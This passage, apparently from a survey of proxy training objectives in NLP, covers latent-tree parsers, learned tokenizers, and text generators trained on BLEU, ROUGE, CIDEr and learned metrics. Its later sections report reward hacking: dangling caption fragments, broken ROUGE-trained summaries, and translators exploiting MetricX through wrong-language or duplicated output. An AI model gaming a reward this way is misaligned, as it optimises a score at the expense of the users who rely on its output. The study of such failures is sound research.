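Together these make up about 41% of the changes. Some of the others may have been needed to keep the tree well formed. Peng and colleagues don't report how many changes would fit one of these patterns by chance, so the figure suggests but doesn't establish that the task reshaped the trees around meaning.

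*Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (Mihaylova, Niculae and Martins, 2020) shows that SPIGOT in effect constructs a target tree for the parser. It starts from the current tree, takes one step in the direction that lowers the task's error, and trains the parser towards the result. The survey *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) adds that methods of this kind replace the true gradient with a substitute, so the usual automatic gradient checks don't apply. Some of the change in the trees may therefore come from the approximation rather than the task.

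Mihaylova and colleagues also tested SPIGOT on artificial data with three hidden, unannotated categories. It scored only 20.5 out of 100 at recovering the categories and got only 77.9% of final answers right. A method that blended the categories instead of choosing one got 93.2% right, slightly more than a system that knew the true categories (92.4%), but its recovery score was only 66.9. Without annotation, good results on the task are weak evidence that a model has found the right structure.

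### When the treebank signal stops

In *Neural Machine Translation with Source-Side Latent Graph Parsing*, Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2017) first trained a parser on a treebank of newspaper text, then built it into an English-to-Japanese translator and trained the whole system on translation alone. The parser could spread its weight over several heads for each word instead of choosing one, and loops were possible.

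Translation training reduced the parser's UAS on newswire from 92.52% to 18.94%, which is lower than the 24.52% of a parser that had learned from translation alone. A trivial baseline would probably score at least as well as either parser trained on translation. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021) report in *Does syntax matter?* that about half the links in a parser's trees for English reviews join neighbouring words. On such text, the better of two simple rules, attaching every word to the one before it or every word to the one after it, must get at least a quarter of the links right.

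The translations nevertheless benefited from the treebank. This table gives scores on BLEU, the usual count of word sequences shared with a reference translation, averaged over five runs:

| Links between English words | 20,000 training pairs | 100,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trees from a treebank parser | 13.34 | 26.83 |
| Every word linked equally to all words | 15.13 | 28.25 |
| None | 15.37 | 28.60 |
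| Learned from translation only | 14.31 | 28.70 |
| Treebank first, then translation | 16.81 | 29.06 |

Translations were worst with fixed treebank trees and best when the parser was first trained on a treebank and then allowed to adapt freely. With about 1.3 million training pairs, the advantage of starting from the treebank shrank to 0.23 points on the test set.

The score fell by more than 70 points, far more than in the other experiments, but the parser's internal states, which the translator also used, could still hold grammatical information after the links had changed. A probe could test this. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka also had to convert a web of weighted links into a tree before scoring it, and they scored newswire although the translation training used scientific abstracts.

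In one of their examples, the adapted translation system did better than the treebank parser. The treebank parser attached *obliquely* to *existed* in "a path which crosses a sphere obliquely existed", while the translation system correctly treated the path as crossing the sphere obliquely.

Continued treebank training may have protected the grammar in SPIGOT, which lost 0.4 points, but the two systems also differed in their tasks, their training data and whether they had to choose a single tree. Nobody in these experiments trained the same system with and without the treebank signal.

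### From parsers to other components

Separate parsers soon became less useful to other systems. In 2021, Dai and colleagues studied sentiment towards particular things, as in "great food but the service was dreadful". They used RoBERTa, a language model trained without a treebank, by predicting hidden words. To extract trees from it, they hid one word, then a second, and measured how much the model's representation of the first word changed. They treated a large change as a link between the two words.

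Dai and colleagues extracted trees from RoBERTa before and after further training, or *fine-tuning*, on sentiment. On Twitter posts, fine-tuning cut the share of links between neighbouring words from 72% to 49%. It also cut the average distance in the tree between the thing discussed and the sentiment words from 5.39 links to 3.55, compared with 4.26 in a parser's trees. Older sentiment classifiers that needed trees did about 1.1 percentage points better with the fine-tuned model's trees than with the parser's. This is evidence that the trees suited the task, but not that they were better English grammar, because Dai and colleagues did not compare them with a treebank. RoBERTa got 87.4% on restaurant reviews without any trees, and adding them made no clear difference.

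Whether fine-tuning helps or harms grammatical structure seems to depend on the task. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) looked for constituents in the attention heads of two language models. Fine-tuning the models to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another raised the average constituency score in the higher layers, while fine-tuning them to judge whether two sentences mean the same lowered it. *Retrofitting Structure-aware Transformer Language Model for End Tasks* (2020) found that the kind of structure also varied, with constituents favoured in sentiment classification and dependencies favoured in finding who did what to whom.

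Recent work on parsers has mostly gone back to evaluating them against treebanks. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) compares conventional parsers with ones built on large language models, and its baselines reach an LAS of about 90% to 92% on English web text. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026) prompts language models with example analyses and also evaluates them by UAS and LAS, and neither paper uses a downstream task as its measure.

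*GrammarRL* (2026) applies proxy tuning to another kind of structure, training language models to write output that obeys a formal grammar without showing them correct outputs. The reward combines how likely the output is given the input with how likely the input is given the output. Each half alone favours a different kind of degenerate output, but together they improved results by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

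*Tokenizers*, which cut text into the pieces that a language model reads, now provide much of the evidence. The linguistic standard for these pieces is the *morpheme*, the smallest unit with a meaning, such as *play* and *-ing* in *playing*. In *Joint Optimization of Tokenization and Downstream Model* (2021), a tokenizer tuned for translation tended to split off the past-tense ending *-ed*. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), models that learned their own pieces while learning to predict text also found *-ing*, but they cut *taxis* into *ta*, *xi* and *s*. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) scores cuts like these by comparing them with a reference. *Ba-ngla-deshi-s* gets an F1 of 0.5 because it separates the plural ending correctly but makes two false cuts, while *mea-do-wl-arks* gets 0 because it has no correct cuts.

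A technical setting can affect where a model cuts text more than the language does. In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most models learned to cut at spaces, but one with a target of one cut for every two bytes learned to cut text into pieces of almost exactly two bytes.

Other researchers have tested whether starting from valid morphemes improves the proxy. The Turkish tokenizer *Morpheus* (2026) matched morphemes better than a standard one (0.61 against 0.44), but the language model using it predicted text 2.8% worse. *Preserving Morphemes* (2026) reports that splitting Nepali words at morpheme boundaries improved prediction by 0.9% to 1.6%. A method that learned where to split without any grammar did equally well, so the grammar only made the boundaries more accurate. On downstream tasks, the only benefit that held up was in recognising names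 not seen in training.

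## Trees learned from a task alone

When Hashimoto and Tsuruoka trained their parser on translation without a treebank, it found the right head for only about a quarter of the words. Latent-tree models for sentence classification learn in much the same way. Their parsers start from random parameters and are trained without correct trees, so training adjusts the trees only to improve classification.

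These models interested researchers because they classified sentences as well as, or better than, systems that used a conventional parser's trees. This suggested that the models might have learned a useful grammar of their own. Williams and colleagues tested this by rebuilding two of the models, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, and examining the trees they produced.

### How RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel build a tree

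Both models represent each word as a list of numbers. A small neural network, the *composition function*, merges the lists of two neighbouring words or phrases into one. The order of these merges defines the sentence's tree. Merging continues until one list represents the whole sentence, and a classifier takes that list as input.

RL-SPINN reads from left to right and keeps unfinished pieces on a *stack*. A *shift* puts the next word on the stack, and a *reduce* merges the top two items. Here are two ways to process "I saw the man":

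| Step | Standard tree | Stack | Reduce whenever possible | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shift | I | shift | I |
| 2 | shift | I, saw | shift | I, saw |
| 3 | shift | I, saw, the | reduce | [I saw] |
| 4 | shift | I, saw, the, man | shift | [I saw], the |
| 5 | reduce | I, saw, [the man] | reduce | [[I saw] the] |
| 6 | reduce | I, [saw [the man]] | shift | [[I saw] the], man |
| 7 | reduce | [I [saw [the man]]] | reduce | [[[I saw] the] man] |

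During training, RL-SPINN chooses its actions partly at random. REINFORCE, a *policy gradient* method, then rewards or penalises all seven actions together, depending on the classifier's answer.

ST-Gumbel compares every neighbouring pair. In "I saw the man", it composes lists for *I saw*, *saw the* and *the man*, and scores each one. If it picks *the man*, that pair becomes a unit, and the next choice is between *I saw* and *saw the man*. Choosing *saw the man* gives the standard tree, while choosing *I saw* gives [[I saw] [the man]]. In training, the model adds random noise to the scores so that it sometimes tries other pairs. It still picks exactly one pair at each step, so ST-Gumbel uses a method related to the straight-through method that SPIGOT modifies. It calculates the training adjustments as if it had blended the candidates according to their scores.

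### Task accuracy and tree quality

The task was *textual entailment*, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Grammar can matter, since "I saw the man with the telescope" implies "The man had a telescope" on only one reading. Williams and colleagues trained the models on almost a million sentence pairs from two collections, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI. They trained each model five times with different random starts and settings, and chose the range of settings by task accuracy alone. They scored the models' trees against the Penn Treebank's trees for *Wall Street Journal* sentences, after converting the treebank's trees to two-way branching.

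The baselines included an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order without a tree. The others were versions of SPINN, the model on which RL-SPINN is based. Some learned to parse from a conventional parser's trees, and some received ready-made trees, including random ones and *balanced* ones, which keep all the words at nearly the same depth. In this table, accuracy is for the best of the five runs, while F1 and agreement between runs are averages:

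| Model | Source of its trees | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | Treebank F1 | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 69.1 | – | – |
| SPINN | Learned from a parser's trees | 66.9 | 53.4 | 71.5 |
| SPINN-NC | Learned from a parser's trees | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| SPINN-PI-NT | Supplied by a parser | 68.2 | – | – |
| SPINN-PI-NT | Random | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| SPINN-PI-NT | Balanced | 68.2 | 21.3 | 100.0 |
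| ST-Gumbel | Learned from the task | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN | Learned from the task | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 |

The fairest comparison for ST-Gumbel is SPINN-NC, which composes phrases the same way but learned to parse from trees. ST-Gumbel was 1.4 points more accurate on the task, but its trees matched the treebank slightly less well than random trees did. A variant with a simpler way of encoding words scored 22.8 on treebank match, slightly above random, so ST-Gumbel's trees are best described as no better than chance. RL-SPINN roughly equalled SPINN, its parser-trained counterpart, on the task, but its trees were clearly worse than random.

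It is less certain that ST-Gumbel's trees helped at all. ST-Gumbel beat the LSTM by only 0.4 points, while its accuracy on development data varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Random trees did almost as well as a parser's trees, but this result depends on a small network that processed the sentence in both directions before any merging. This network gave each word's vector information about its neighbours. Without it, the model had only the trees to put words in context, and grammatical trees helped a little. Accuracy was then 67.6% with a parser's trees, 66.5% with balanced trees and 66.2% with random ones.

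### Why agreement between runs can mislead

If the task led a model to a particular grammar, separate runs should arrive at similar trees. *Self-F1* measures this. It takes the trees $T_i$ and $T_j$ that two runs give the same sentences, computes the bracketing F1 between them, and averages over all pairs of $R$ runs:

$$\text{self-F1} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} F_1(T_i, T_j)$$

Left-branching explains nearly all of RL-SPINN's self-F1 of 92.7 across the ten pairs of its five runs, so the score is not strong evidence of a grammar that every run rediscovers. The model's trees had an average F1 of 95.0 against strictly left-branching trees. All binary trees for a sentence have the same number of units, so if two trees each share 95% of their units with the left-branching tree, they must share at least 95 + 95 − 100 = 90% with each other.

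Left-branching trees are easy to learn because a model can produce them by reducing whenever possible, regardless of the words. They also make RL-SPINN close to an ordinary network that processes words in order. Williams and colleagues could tune RL-SPINN to produce less trivial trees, like those in its original publication, with an F1 of up to 41.7 against a parser's trees. When they tuned it for task accuracy alone, the trees became almost entirely left-branching.

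Balanced trees agree perfectly for the same reason, so self-F1 means little unless researchers also compare the trees with trivial ones. On their invented grammar, Kemal and Lieck kept the models that agreed most with the others. This method has the same weakness because it relies on bad models failing in different ways. RL-SPINN's runs all failed in the same way, so a developer who used agreement to choose from a mix of good and bad models could keep the left-branching ones.

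### Could the task have found a better grammar?

A low treebank score wouldn't matter if ST-Gumbel had found a grammar that suited the task better than the annotators' scheme. Wu notes that supplying a conventional parser's trees has lowered performance in several studies of latent structure. Wu also suggests that treating both nouns equally in a phrase such as *cats and dogs* may be a better way to combine their meanings than making the first noun the head, as Universal Dependencies does.

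A grammar that differs from the Penn Treebank's should still treat similar phrases alike, and its units should pass constituency tests, which don't depend on the treebank. ST-Gumbel's trees had some regularities. The model joined the first two words in 77.4% of sentences, compared with about 50% for random or balanced trees. This is right for a sentence that starts with *the man*, but it also produced the invalid unit *Kings frequently*. The model usually joined *not* to the next word, even in *not at all*, where this produces the unit *not at*.

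Williams and colleagues found that the trees did not treat prepositions, articles and modifiers consistently. One tree grouped *the students acted with* as a unit, although it cannot stand alone as an answer to any question. This grouping broke up *with horror*, which can answer "How did the students react?" Another tree grouped *discussed the*, separating *the* from *Nazi angle*, although the pronoun *it* can replace the whole phrase *the Nazi angle*.

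ST-Gumbel often grouped a verb with its subject instead of its object. Such groups are unusual, but the "I saw, and you photographed, the man" test gives them some support. They are therefore easier to defend than *discussed the*, which fails both the substitution test and the stand-alone answer test.

Disagreement between runs is weaker evidence by itself, because several grammars might suit the task equally well. But each grammar would still need to be consistent within its run, and ST-Gumbel's trees were not. Its treatment of negation is the most promising sign of useful structure, but even that doesn't depend on where the phrase ends.

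### The same result with other parsers

RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel might simply have been poor parsers. In *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers*, Maillard and Clark (2018) repeated the analysis with two other parsers. One was a chart parser, which compares every way of building each span of words. The other was a shift-reduce parser that keeps several promising action sequences at once, so it can learn without REINFORCE. They trained each parser five times on SNLI and five times on SNLI plus MultiNLI. The reference trees came from the Stanford Parser, a conventional parser, so they contain some errors.

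| Training data and parser | Accuracy (%) | F1 with Stanford Parser | Random trees | Self-F1 | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both collections, chart | 69.1 | 23.7 | 27.0 | 45.9 | 32.6 |
| Both collections, shift-reduce | 69.0 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 46.6 | 32.6 |
| SNLI, chart | 82.2 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 35.9 |
| SNLI, shift-reduce | 83.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 60.0 | 35.9 |

Accuracy was again competitive, and the trees still scored at or below chance. The new shift-reduce parser leaned towards left-branching trees, but its F1 against them was only 40.6 on the combined data, compared with 95.0 for RL-SPINN. Changing how a shift-reduce parser learns can therefore keep it from producing trivial trees without making its trees grammatical.

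Self-F1 was higher on SNLI than on the combined data. Random trees also agree more on SNLI, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The parsers achieved about 37% of the possible agreement above chance on SNLI and about 20% on the combined data. Maillard and Clark suggest that MultiNLI's longer sentences and mixture of genres, including telephone conversations, make it harder to learn consistent trees.

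The two kinds of parser also agreed with each other (F1 of 55.0 on SNLI and 42.6 on the combined data) almost as much as runs of the same parser did. So the task and its sentences influenced the trees in a repeatable way, but not towards English phrases.

### What classifiers need from a tree

One possible influence is the distance between each word and the final list. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, supplied different kinds of tree to the same network and tested it on ten tasks, averaging five runs each. Here are five of the tasks, using the version of the network that first reads the sentence in both directions. The latent trees come from ST-Gumbel, and the last two rows are BLEU scores:

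| Task | Parser's trees | Latent trees | Balanced | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 92.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
| Entailment | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| English–Chinese translation | 22.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.1 |
| Reproducing the input | 72.9 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

The differences were too small to matter on most classification tasks. Right-branching trees were clearly best on the last two tasks, which required the system to write a sentence.

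Shi and colleagues attribute this to the number of merges each word passes through. In a right-branching tree of 32 words, the first word is one merge from the top and the last is 31 merges away. In a balanced tree, every word is five merges away. Early words matter most to a system that writes from left to right, because a mistake at the beginning damages the rest of the output, and right-branching trees keep those words close to the final list. Balanced trees suit classification because the important word could be anywhere.

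ST-Gumbel seems to have learned to keep its trees shallow, which makes the composition function easier to train. The average depth of a word in its trees was 4.1 merges, compared with 3.9 in balanced trees and 5.7 in the Stanford Parser's trees. Shallowness can't fully explain ST-Gumbel's success, though, because it reached 69.5% on MultiNLI, while a model given balanced trees reached only 68.2%. Williams and colleagues say that they don't have a fully satisfying explanation.

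### A task that needs the correct tree

If entailment and topic classification hardly need grammar, bad trees don't prove that a model is unable to learn good ones. Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, built a task to separate these possibilities. Its examples are nested calculations on single digits, such as:

```
[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]
```

The inner list gives 4, the smaller of 4 and 7, so the answer is 9, the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0. The grouping matters, because if MIN came one place earlier and also covered the 9, the answer would be 4. The other operations are the median and the last digit of a sum, and the model has to learn from examples what each one does.

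A network that reads from left to right has to store every unfinished list, so the memory it needs grows with the depth of nesting. If a network merges along the correct tree, it needs to track only one list at a time. Trees that differ greatly from the correct one make the problem much harder.

| Model | Best accuracy (%) | Mean of four runs (%) | Mean F1 with correct trees | Self-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
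| Tree network with correct trees | 98.7 | – | 100 | – |
| LSTM | 74.4 | 71.5 | – | – |
| RL-SPINN | 64.8 | 60.7 | 39.8 | 30.8 |
| ST-Gumbel | 61.0 | 57.6 | 44.5 | 32.3 |

Both latent-tree models did worse than the LSTM, which has no tree. Their F1 was well above the 24.2 of random trees, but strictly left-branching trees scored 41.6, so the models' scores are hardly evidence of parsing. Self-F1 was close to the 30.1 of random trees. One run of RL-SPINN reached an F1 of 71.1, but another reached only 18.5.

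Nangia and Bowman suspect that the models kept changing their parsing strategy, so the composition function never had stable trees to learn from. Increasing the training set from 90,000 to 990,000 examples helped the latent-tree models less than it helped the LSTM. Better trees would have greatly improved the proxy score on ListOps, but training failed to find them, so the problem was the learning procedure.

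### Learning procedures that find the tree

Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, solved ListOps by changing that procedure to address *coadaptation*. The composition function gets a precise training signal and learns quickly, while the parser gets a noisy one and learns slowly. The composition function therefore adapts to whatever trees the parser produces early on. A better tree may then give a worse answer because the composition function hasn't adapted to it, so training does little to improve the parser.

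Havrylov and colleagues gave the parser and the composition function separate parameters, so that one could change without the other. They also made two changes to REINFORCE:

- **A baseline for each example.** A long calculation is harder than a short one, so its trees tend to earn less than the recent average even when they are good. The new method compares a sampled tree's reward with the reward for the tree that the parser currently prefers for the same calculation.
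- **Repeated, limited updates.** A method called PPO adjusts the parser several times on the same examples, up to 15 times here. If $p_{\text{old}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(t)$ are the probabilities of a tree before and after an adjustment, PPO removes the incentive to push their ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. The parser can therefore catch up with the composition function without changing too abruptly.

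Neither change worked alone. These are average accuracies on ListOps:

| Baseline for the reward | Without PPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| Moving average of recent rewards | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| Parser's preferred tree for the same example | 64.0 | 99.2 |

With both changes, all five runs scored at least 98.2%. With PPO and the moving average, the best run reached 96.0% and the worst 59.4%. Accuracy fell to 64.7% when the parser and the composition function shared parameters. With a different standard optimiser, it averaged 73.0%, although the best run reached 99.0%. The successful model lost little accuracy on calculations of up to 1,000 symbols, although it was trained on calculations of at most 130.

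Havrylov and colleagues infer from the accuracy that the model found the correct trees. *Ordered Memory* (2019) measured the trees of a different model directly and reports 99.9% accuracy and an F1 of 100 in three runs. Models can therefore learn correct trees from a task alone, at least when the task requires them and brackets mark where each list begins and ends. English has no such brackets, so a method that succeeds on ListOps may not find English phrases.

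When Havrylov and colleagues trained their improved model on entailment and sentiment, it again produced mostly nearly balanced trees. Two of the four MultiNLI models became left-branching. They attribute this collapse to omitting a term that encourages the parser to explore different trees and to using only one PPO update at a time. Their search for the best task accuracy had selected both settings. The model still averaged 70.7% on MultiNLI, higher than ST-Gumbel's best run. The better learning procedure helped on ListOps because that task had a structure to learn. On entailment, tuning for the proxy, task accuracy, could switch off parts of the procedure with no apparent loss of accuracy.

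### Structure that was never there

The latent parsers in these experiments started with no knowledge of English grammar, so training couldn't have destroyed any. RL-SPINN's F1 of 13.2 is below the random score of 21.3 because left-branching trees fit English badly. Random trees contain no information about English either, so even a fall from 21.3 to 13.2 during training would be a change in tree shape, not a loss of grammatical knowledge. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's parser, by contrast, had learned English structure from a treebank before translation training changed its trees.

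Merialdo could stop training while the tags were still good, but a latent-tree model may not produce good trees at any point in training. Williams and colleagues scored only finished models, so their results don't rule out a brief early peak in tree quality. Unless there is one, developers who want grammatical trees have to add information about structure, through a treebank, a task that needs the trees, or a different training objective.

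ST-Gumbel's runs reached similar accuracy with different trees, which fits the explanation that the proxy doesn't determine the structure. RL-SPINN fits this explanation less well. All its runs ended with nearly the same trees, probably because left-branching was the easiest strategy to learn and the task didn't penalise it much.

### Trees from models that learn from text

A pretrained language model may already contain grammatical structure before it is trained on a task, and that training could remove some of it. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment but didn't compare its trees with a treebank, so it is unknown whether the model lost any grammatical structure.

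Text seems to be a better training signal for structure than classification labels. Wu observes that models trained to predict or reproduce text can recover familiar grammatical structure with decent accuracy, and calls the reason an open question. One likely reason is that predicting every word requires more detail about a sentence than choosing one of three labels.

Inconsistency between runs is still a problem. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) applied tests like those of Williams and colleagues to three newer language models that build trees while learning to predict text. They trained each model three times on about 100 million tokens of English, and none produced fully consistent trees from run to run.

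StructFormer and UDGN build dependency structures, but these had little in common with a conventional parser's. StructFormer's UAS ranged from 14.4% to 25.5% across runs, and UDGN's was about 20%. Arps and colleagues compared the models' structures separately with a rule that links every word to the previous word and a rule that links every word to the next, so they concluded that neither model's structures resemble trivial ones. But adding the two figures shows that between 80% and 86% of StructFormer's links, and between 61% and 68% of UDGN's, connect adjacent words. As with Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's translation-trained parsers, a rule that always picks the same neighbour might score just as well.

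GPST, which builds constituency trees, did better. One run had an F1 of 41.1 against a parser's trees. But the trees from its three runs differed in how left-branching they were, with F1 scores of 16.4, 29.9 and 39.8 against strictly left-branching trees.

Arps and colleagues also trained the models on artificial languages made of nested brackets, where the correct structure is known. On these languages, GPST's trees were consistent between runs, and with 64 kinds of bracket they contained about 88% of the correct units. GPST's inconsistency on English may come from a weakness in the model or its training, or, as Arps and colleagues also suggest, from the difficulty of inferring a sentence's structure from text alone.

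## Text generators trained on a quality score

Linguistic validity is part of the intended target for a translator or summariser because users read everything it writes, whereas users of a sentence classifier never see its latent trees. For years, however, the usual proxy was the number of words the output shared with a human-written text.

### Scores that count shared words

*Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) describes the main scores of this kind. BLEU, designed for translation, takes the geometric mean of the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference. If the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r > c$, BLEU multiplies this mean by $e^{1-r/c}$ to penalize the missing length. ROUGE, designed for summaries, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2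 counts shared pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. CIDEr, designed for image captions, compares the output with several people's captions of the same image and gives less weight to sequences that are common in captions generally.

None of these scores checks whether a sentence is finished. Suppose that a person has captioned an image "a man is riding a horse on a beach". Four possible outputs score as follows:

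| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| a man is riding a horse on a beach | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a man is riding a horse on a | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| a man is riding a horse on a road | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| a man is riding a horse | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The fragment ending in "on a" scores higher than the complete caption that names the wrong place, and much higher than the short caption that names no place. After writing "on a", a system raises its expected BLEU score by adding *beach* if the word has more than a 14% chance of being right. Under ROUGE-L the chance has to be above 47%, so a system that can't identify the background scores higher on average by stopping at *a*.

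### Fragments that earn points

Captioning systems trained on CIDEr learned to end captions mid-phrase. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two systems on likelihood and then used REINFORCE to raise their CIDEr scores. After likelihood training alone, no captions ended in phrases such as "with a" or "on a", but almost half did after CIDEr training. The caption "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1 on CIDEr, far above the average.

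Guo and colleagues then deleted the dangling phrases and scored the captions again:

| System | Likelihood training | CIDEr training | CIDEr training, endings deleted | Captions with bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 | 46.4% |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 | 43.7% |

Deleting the last two words of the clock-tower caption leaves good English, but deletions like this one lowered the average score. The first system lost 5.7 of the 12.0 points it had gained from CIDEr training, and the second lost 4.9 of its 10.6, so nearly half of the improvement came from the deleted fragments.

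A year earlier, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had found similar damage in summaries of news articles. They also began with likelihood training, then trained the system to raise ROUGE-L. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts), without knowing which system had written it.

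| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Likelihood, then ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

The most common fault was short, broken sentences near the end. One summary of a motor-racing story began with whole sentences from the article and then continued "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the more readable summary from likelihood training scored 41.58. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

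A trivial baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article gets a ROUGE-1 of 39.2, which is higher than the likelihood-trained system's score and only two points below the ROUGE-trained system's.

If readability is the true reward, this is reward hacking. Paulus and colleagues had people rate only finished systems, so the ratings don't show whether readability rose before it fell, as the true reward does in the over-optimisation curves of reward models.

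### Gains that readers did not notice

A score can also rise without any visible effect on readers. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an English-to-French translator that its developers trained on likelihood and then refined with reinforcement learning. The reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

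| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, refined on the reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

The developers offered three possible reasons for the flat ratings: too few sentences, too small a gain in BLEU, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality. The first two are plausible. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would raise the rating by only about 0.14, which might not be detectable with 500 sentences. So the result is weak evidence that the refinement was useless and no evidence that it did harm. The developers doubted the refinement enough to leave it out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger data.

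Caglayan and colleagues found a more basic reason to distrust small gains. Using data sets with several human texts for each item, they scored each human text against the others, then scored a system's output against the same groups of references.

| Task | BLEU, people | BLEU, system | CIDEr, people | CIDEr, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English image captions | 19.5 | 30.3 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| English video captions | 24.1 | 30.6 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
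| Chinese video captions | 17.3 | 25.3 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Chinese–English translation | 38.2 | 41.8 | 2.20 | 2.13 |

The system scored higher than people on BLEU in every task, and on CIDEr in two of the four. People describe the same image in different words, so a system that always chooses the most typical wording can overlap more with a group's descriptions than any one person's description does. Caglayan and colleagues gave every video in a test set the same caption, "A man is playing". This scored 30.6 on BLEU, against 47.9 for one of the best systems, but did much worse on CIDEr, with 0.15 against 0.78.

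Common function words contribute heavily to these counts. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced every *a* in a set of human captions with a meaningless marker, BLEU fell from 19.95 to 9.20. Replacing an equal number of random content words lowered it only to 13.63. Adding an extra "with a" is therefore an easy way to match the references.

### Scores learned from human judgement

Newer scores come from neural networks trained on people's ratings. These networks can score a good paraphrase highly even if it shares few words with the reference, and some need no reference. But a network that predicts ratings well can still be a poor reward. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three causes.

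Annotators may repeat the same mistake. To study this, Pang and colleagues used number puzzles in place of text, because a program can check them. They trained a reward model on a million completed Sudoku grids, half of them valid. The grids labelled valid included 500 invalid ones, all ending in 7, and no other grid ended in 7. The reward model reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but in a separate test it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. A generator trained on this reward soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of all its grids were valid. For a generator trained on likelihood alone, with the same 500 errors in its data, 74.7% were valid.

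A harmless feature may correlate with good ratings by chance. Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked the errors. Ellipses ("...") fell outside the marked errors 98.3% of the time, so they earned high rewards. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for likelihood training. In another run, the word *conduct* earned high rewards in the same way, and the model produced clauses such as "the many persons have been able to conduct attention".

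Training may also produce outputs unlike any that people have rated, which is a case of extremal Goodhart. BLEURT is a metric trained on experts' ratings of translations, hardly any of which were very repetitive. When Pang and colleagues used it to train a German–English translator, the average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more repetitive. BLEURT did not penalize the repetition. Translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats averaged 42.7, and those with under 20% averaged 42.3.

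Large language models have the same problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate between about 100 languages. Their reward was MetricX, a leading learned metric, in a mode that needs no reference translation. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX hardly distinguishes between languages. When the task was to translate into Chinese, it gave a Korean translation −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0 (best).

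A much smaller model learned to exploit a different loophole by writing the translation twice in 100% of its outputs. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation, so the second copy took the place of the reference.

### When a second metric agrees

Nobody needs a second metric to notice Korean in place of Chinese. Subtler errors are harder to catch, and researchers have often checked for them by scoring the output with a metric that played no part in producing it. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this practice. They did not train a translator on a metric. They generated 128 translations of each passage and kept the one that a metric rated highest, a form of best-of-n sampling. These are average scores for ordinary output and for translations chosen with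 the metric MetricX-QE:

| Metric | Type | Ordinary output | Chosen with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | Learned | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Learned | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | Learned | 76.8 | 78.3 |
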